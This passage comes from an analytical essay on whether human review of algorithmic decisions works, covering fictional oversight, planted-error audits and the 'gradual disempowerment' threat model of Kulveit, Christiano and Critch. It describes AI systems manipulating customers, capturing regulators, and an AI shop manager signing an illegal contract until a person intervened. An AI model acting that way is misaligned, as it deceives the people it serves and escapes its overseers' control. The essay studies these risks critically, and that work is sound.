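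Another reply is that companies usually bear the financial cost. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause while doing their jobs, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Regulators fined Uber over its drivers' accounts and Knight Capital over its trading, but did not pursue the staff who had reviewed the fraud alerts or missed the eighth server. Elish's case studies show how blame can shift downwards, but they do not measure how often it does.

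Her argument is more persuasive for consequences that an employer cannot bear for an employee, such as a criminal record, a lost professional licence or dismissal. It also applies to how companies describe failures. When Amazon blamed its cloud interruption on "user error", it drew attention to one engineer's permissions and away from the tool's plan to delete the environment. Even if Amazon was right about the cause, this explanation may have protected the tool's reputation.

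### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that many relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. The research he reviewed suggested that people mostly cannot do this well. Green argued that the policies therefore provided a false sense of security, since a government could adopt a flawed algorithm and present it as safe because an official oversaw it. Vendors and agencies could then blame the official for the algorithm's errors.

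Green wanted government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, by showing that an algorithm was appropriate for the decision and that any human oversight they proposed had worked in tests. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. His evidence and remedy concern governments. A private bank has no voters to consult, but a regulator could demand the same tests before the bank used a credit model.

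Oversight rules can expose a sham review as well as legitimise one, which is a good reply to Green. The Amsterdam appeal judges could reject Uber's account of its reviewers because European law required them to consider whether a person had really decided. Without such a rule, the quality of the review would not have mattered to the drivers' claim. Much depends on how the rule is worded, as with California's laws on medical denials and dismissals.

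Testing an algorithm in advance also cannot replace attention to unusual cases. A credit model could pass every test and still reject the baker, because few applicants have a burst water main. Green objects to assuming that human involvement in such decisions is effective, though he does not propose removing people from them. The evidence reviewed so far supports his objection. Some experts did better, as did merchants ordering fast-growing spare parts, but those results would not justify trusting a reviewer whose performance nobody had measured.

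*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece with no new data, proposes ways to measure nominal oversight, which it calls "fictional human oversight". It recommends setting a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, recording how often reviewers override or escalate, and planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

Planting errors would let the bank estimate how many mistakes its officers miss, which it cannot learn from override rates. If it added 50 applications with deliberately wrong recommendations to a batch of 5,000 real ones and the officers caught 10, their detection rate would be 20%. If 2% of the real recommendations were also wrong, and equally hard to spot, the officers would miss about 80 of those 100 errors.

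The bank would have to remove the planted cases before any letters went out, and officers who expected a test might read more carefully than usual. Firms also have a reason not to run such a test, because a regulator or a rejected applicant could later use a poor result as evidence that senior managers knew their safeguard did not work.

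## Whether delegation inside firms could add up to a loss of human control

A bank whose loan officers caught only 10 of 50 planted errors could still fix the problem by giving them more time, or by going back to deciding loans without software. Some AI researchers doubt that firms will always have these options. They argue that many decisions to delegate, each sensible for the firm that makes it, could together leave people with little influence over the economy.

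*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that delegation to AI could add up to a loss of human control. The term refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and individuals could bring this about just by following their ordinary incentives, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that plots against people. The argument, also published as a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, rests on reasoning and historical comparisons, not on experiments.

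### Two earlier versions

Christiano (2019) observes in *What failure looks like* that machine learning favours goals people can measure quickly. Profit, for example, is a rough measure of a company's value to its customers. Software that keeps getting better at raising profit may eventually do so by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would still own the companies, but advisers would mislead them about how much influence they had. Christiano expected people to correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures, until the system became too complex for them to understand.

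*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one, companies with automated management trade fastest with each other and form a "production web" across industries such as construction, materials and utilities. The web eventually needs no human workers or customers, so its companies have no commercial reason to protect people.

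Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The estimate is Critch's personal judgement, and there is far too little research on companies to support a number.

Four premises connect ordinary business decisions to such an outcome.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
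|---|---|
| Competition rewards firms that delegate | Firms that drop human review outgrow similar firms that keep it, and rivals copy them for that reason |
| People lose the skill to take decisions back | Employees do worse without AI after using it, and firms cannot restore the old way of working |
| Institutions that no longer need human work respond less to human interests | Companies and governments treat people worse as they come to depend on them less |
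| No single firm can stop alone | Firms that want to keep human review give it up, or lose business because they keep it |

### Does competition reward delegation?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers, so companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind. AI also has advantages unrelated to the quality of its decisions. A bank can copy software for the price of the computing power, but training a loan officer takes years. The bank must also pay the officer at least the minimum wage and follow employment law, and few comparable rules apply to software.

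How quickly this would drive out careful firms depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two banks start out equally large. One lets software decide on loans and grows at a yearly rate *d*, and the other keeps its loan officers and grows at a rate *h*. After *t* years:

Automated bank's share of their combined business = (1 + d)ᵗ ÷ [(1 + d)ᵗ + (1 + h)ᵗ]

If the automated bank grows by 5% a year and the careful bank by 3%, the automated bank's share is just under 60% after 20 years, and the careful bank is still a serious competitor. If the automated bank grows by 13% a year instead, its share reaches 86%. The premise therefore holds only if the automated bank has a large and lasting advantage.

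Firms that invest in AI tend to grow faster. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which proposes a typology of AI use in organisations, summarises several studies of this. One study of American firms from 2010 to 2018 found that those investing in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Another linked AI adoption in France from 2018 to 2020 to higher sales and employment. Both studies predate today's AI agents. They also measured whether firms used AI, not whether they let it make decisions, and a firm can use AI to design products without removing any of its existing approvals.

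The direction of causation is also uncertain. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that the link between AI adoption and market value became much weaker after accounting for lasting differences between firms, which suggests that highly valued firms are more likely to adopt AI. To explain its results, the paper cites competitive pressure on large firms as one reason for adoption, but it did not measure that pressure.

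Evidence that firms delegate because their rivals did is weaker still. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulation in which a cautious financial firm buys an AI system because most of the market already has one, giving the reason that "we're falling behind competitors". But a model playing the part of a company may simply reproduce what companies often say. Records showing why real firms removed an approval step would be much better evidence.

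Some of the company cases partly support this argument. Human overrides of software reduced average profit at the spare-parts retailer, and careful review would have been a poor investment for Cigna. But overrides raised profit on fast-growing products, so competition may push firms to reduce human decisions without eliminating them.

### Do people lose the skill to take decisions back?

Kulveit and colleagues think skills could decline even before AI takes over a task, because firms and workers stop investing in abilities they expect AI to replace. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, adds that reviewers lose skill when they don't practice. For instance, a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

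The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). This appears to be the study behind the 6% fall in tumour detection that Bengio and colleagues report. The fall was in fact six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

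Budzyń and colleagues looked back at records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

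Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or detection may vary with the season. The study also covered a short period in one country.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

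| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but the trial did not show that they had learned anything lasting from it. Since AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' results, they may never have relied on it much.

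The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. In its last phase, three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies, and a larger share of patients had symptoms. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%, close to the Polish result. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, but it covered only six people.

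Even the Polish result falls well short of the premise, because those doctors could still examine patients without AI, and practice might restore their detection rate. The World Economic Forum article recommends such practice, comparing it to pilots regularly flying without the autopilot. A company may lose more when its people leave. Amazon's buyers mostly moved to other work, so the company would have to recruit and train new ones before people could take over its ordering again.

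### Does human work keep institutions responsive?

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because companies and governments need their work. This second influence is easy to overlook because no economy has ever run without it. Labour has received about 60% of US gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

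The main evidence is the history of oil states. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes them less answerable to citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

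The premise is hard to test in advance. A stable labour share suggests that the change has not yet begun on a large scale. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If the model is right, good wages today are only weak evidence against a later collapse.

Individual firms show the problem on a small scale. Cigna's batch denials became public partly because former doctors described them to reporters, and an Anthropic employee stopped the shop's AI managers from signing an illegal onion contract. In both cases, someone inside knew what was happening and could object. A company that fully automated its claims or purchasing would have fewer such people.

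### Could one firm stop alone?

In his discussion of the production web, Critch describes a board that meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that they agree on the company's aims. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, but they accept this to keep up with competitors. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but none wants to go first, and competition law may discourage them from agreeing to do it together.

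Both Christiano and Kulveit et al. make the same point about countries. A country that limits AI to protect its people could fall behind economically, and the most powerful economies would then be the ones where people have the least influence.

None of the documented cases involves a firm that wanted to keep human review and lost business because of it. Amazon voluntarily tightened its reviews after outages, but the outages had given it a commercial reason to do so. JumpCloud's survey found that fewer organisations were requiring advance review of high-risk AI actions, but it does not establish why.

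A rule that binds every competitor would remove the disadvantage of being the first firm to limit delegation. The EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, requires all platforms to have a human decide on suspensions. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mostly as stopgaps, because firms gain more from evading a rule the more it reduces their profits. California's $500 penalty for dismissing a worker without human review may be low enough to encourage evasion.

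### AI that serves its users

Critch's automated chief executive does what its board asks, and critics have questioned why a company run by such a system would harm its own shareholders. A loyal system could keep paying them profits and warn them of the danger. AI that follows its users' wishes could also give people more control, as when the baker uses it to understand a refusal and write her appeal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deference to AI as disempowering only if it has further effects, such as distorting a person's picture of reality or her values.

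Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this objection, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But they reply that every system could follow its instructions while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want. Critch similarly blames companies' failure to bargain with one another, which loyal AI would not automatically fix.

An AI assistant that serves its user can also hurt someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this in simulated grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. It measures a person's control as "empowerment" and identifies conditions under which an assistant that increases the user's empowerment reduces the bystander's. The simulation cannot show how common this is in business, but RealPage's software raises the same concern because it works for landlords, while tenants pay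 the rents.

Critics add that a highly productive economy could support people at very little cost, so competition need not squeeze them out. Critch accepts this for the long run but thinks companies that ignore human interests could win a decisive lead early on. The dispute is therefore largely about how big that early advantage would be, which nobody has measured.

### Would people push back?

Owners, customers, courts and regulators already constrain companies, including Uber and RealPage. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies also influence the people and institutions that constrain them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape public policy and public attitudes. Relying on one institution to restrain another can also create a new dependence. For example, if governments tax AI companies and pay citizens an income, the citizens become financially dependent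 on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects organised resistance, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters' union, which demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects the United States, China and the EU to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

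This criticism is somewhat overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to whether institutions can check one another. But they say little about organised conflict, and their suggestion that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it is speculative. Jedlička's own examples are mixed, as he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. His alternative is also worrying, because he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious social upheaval.

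Firms correct some mistakes without outside pressure, because they have a reason to reverse delegation that loses money. They have no such reason when delegation is profitable and the harm falls on others, such as patients whose insurer wrongly refuses care. Christiano argues that repairing small failures quickly could also be a problem, because society may then never get a medium-sized warning that prompts a wider response.

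A more sceptical view is that people have long depended on markets and bureaucracies that nobody fully controls. Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether AI's aims were worse than shareholders' aims. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier institutions were made up of people, who could refuse orders, and that those institutions eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This answer works only if AI can replace nearly all human labour, including the work of supervising other AI. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper still needed people's help, though it improved considerably within a year.

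### Measuring a gradual loss

Recent work has added more theory than evidence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for example, argues that institutions would come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. This describes a motive, and testing it would require data on how many decisions institutions have handed over to AI.

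Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI primarily makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Existing surveys mostly count firms that use AI or allow it some autonomy, so they cannot provide either figure. Researchers would also need to check how carefully people review AI's decisions, because the records can show the same approval whether someone reviewed a decision carefully or just clicked a button.
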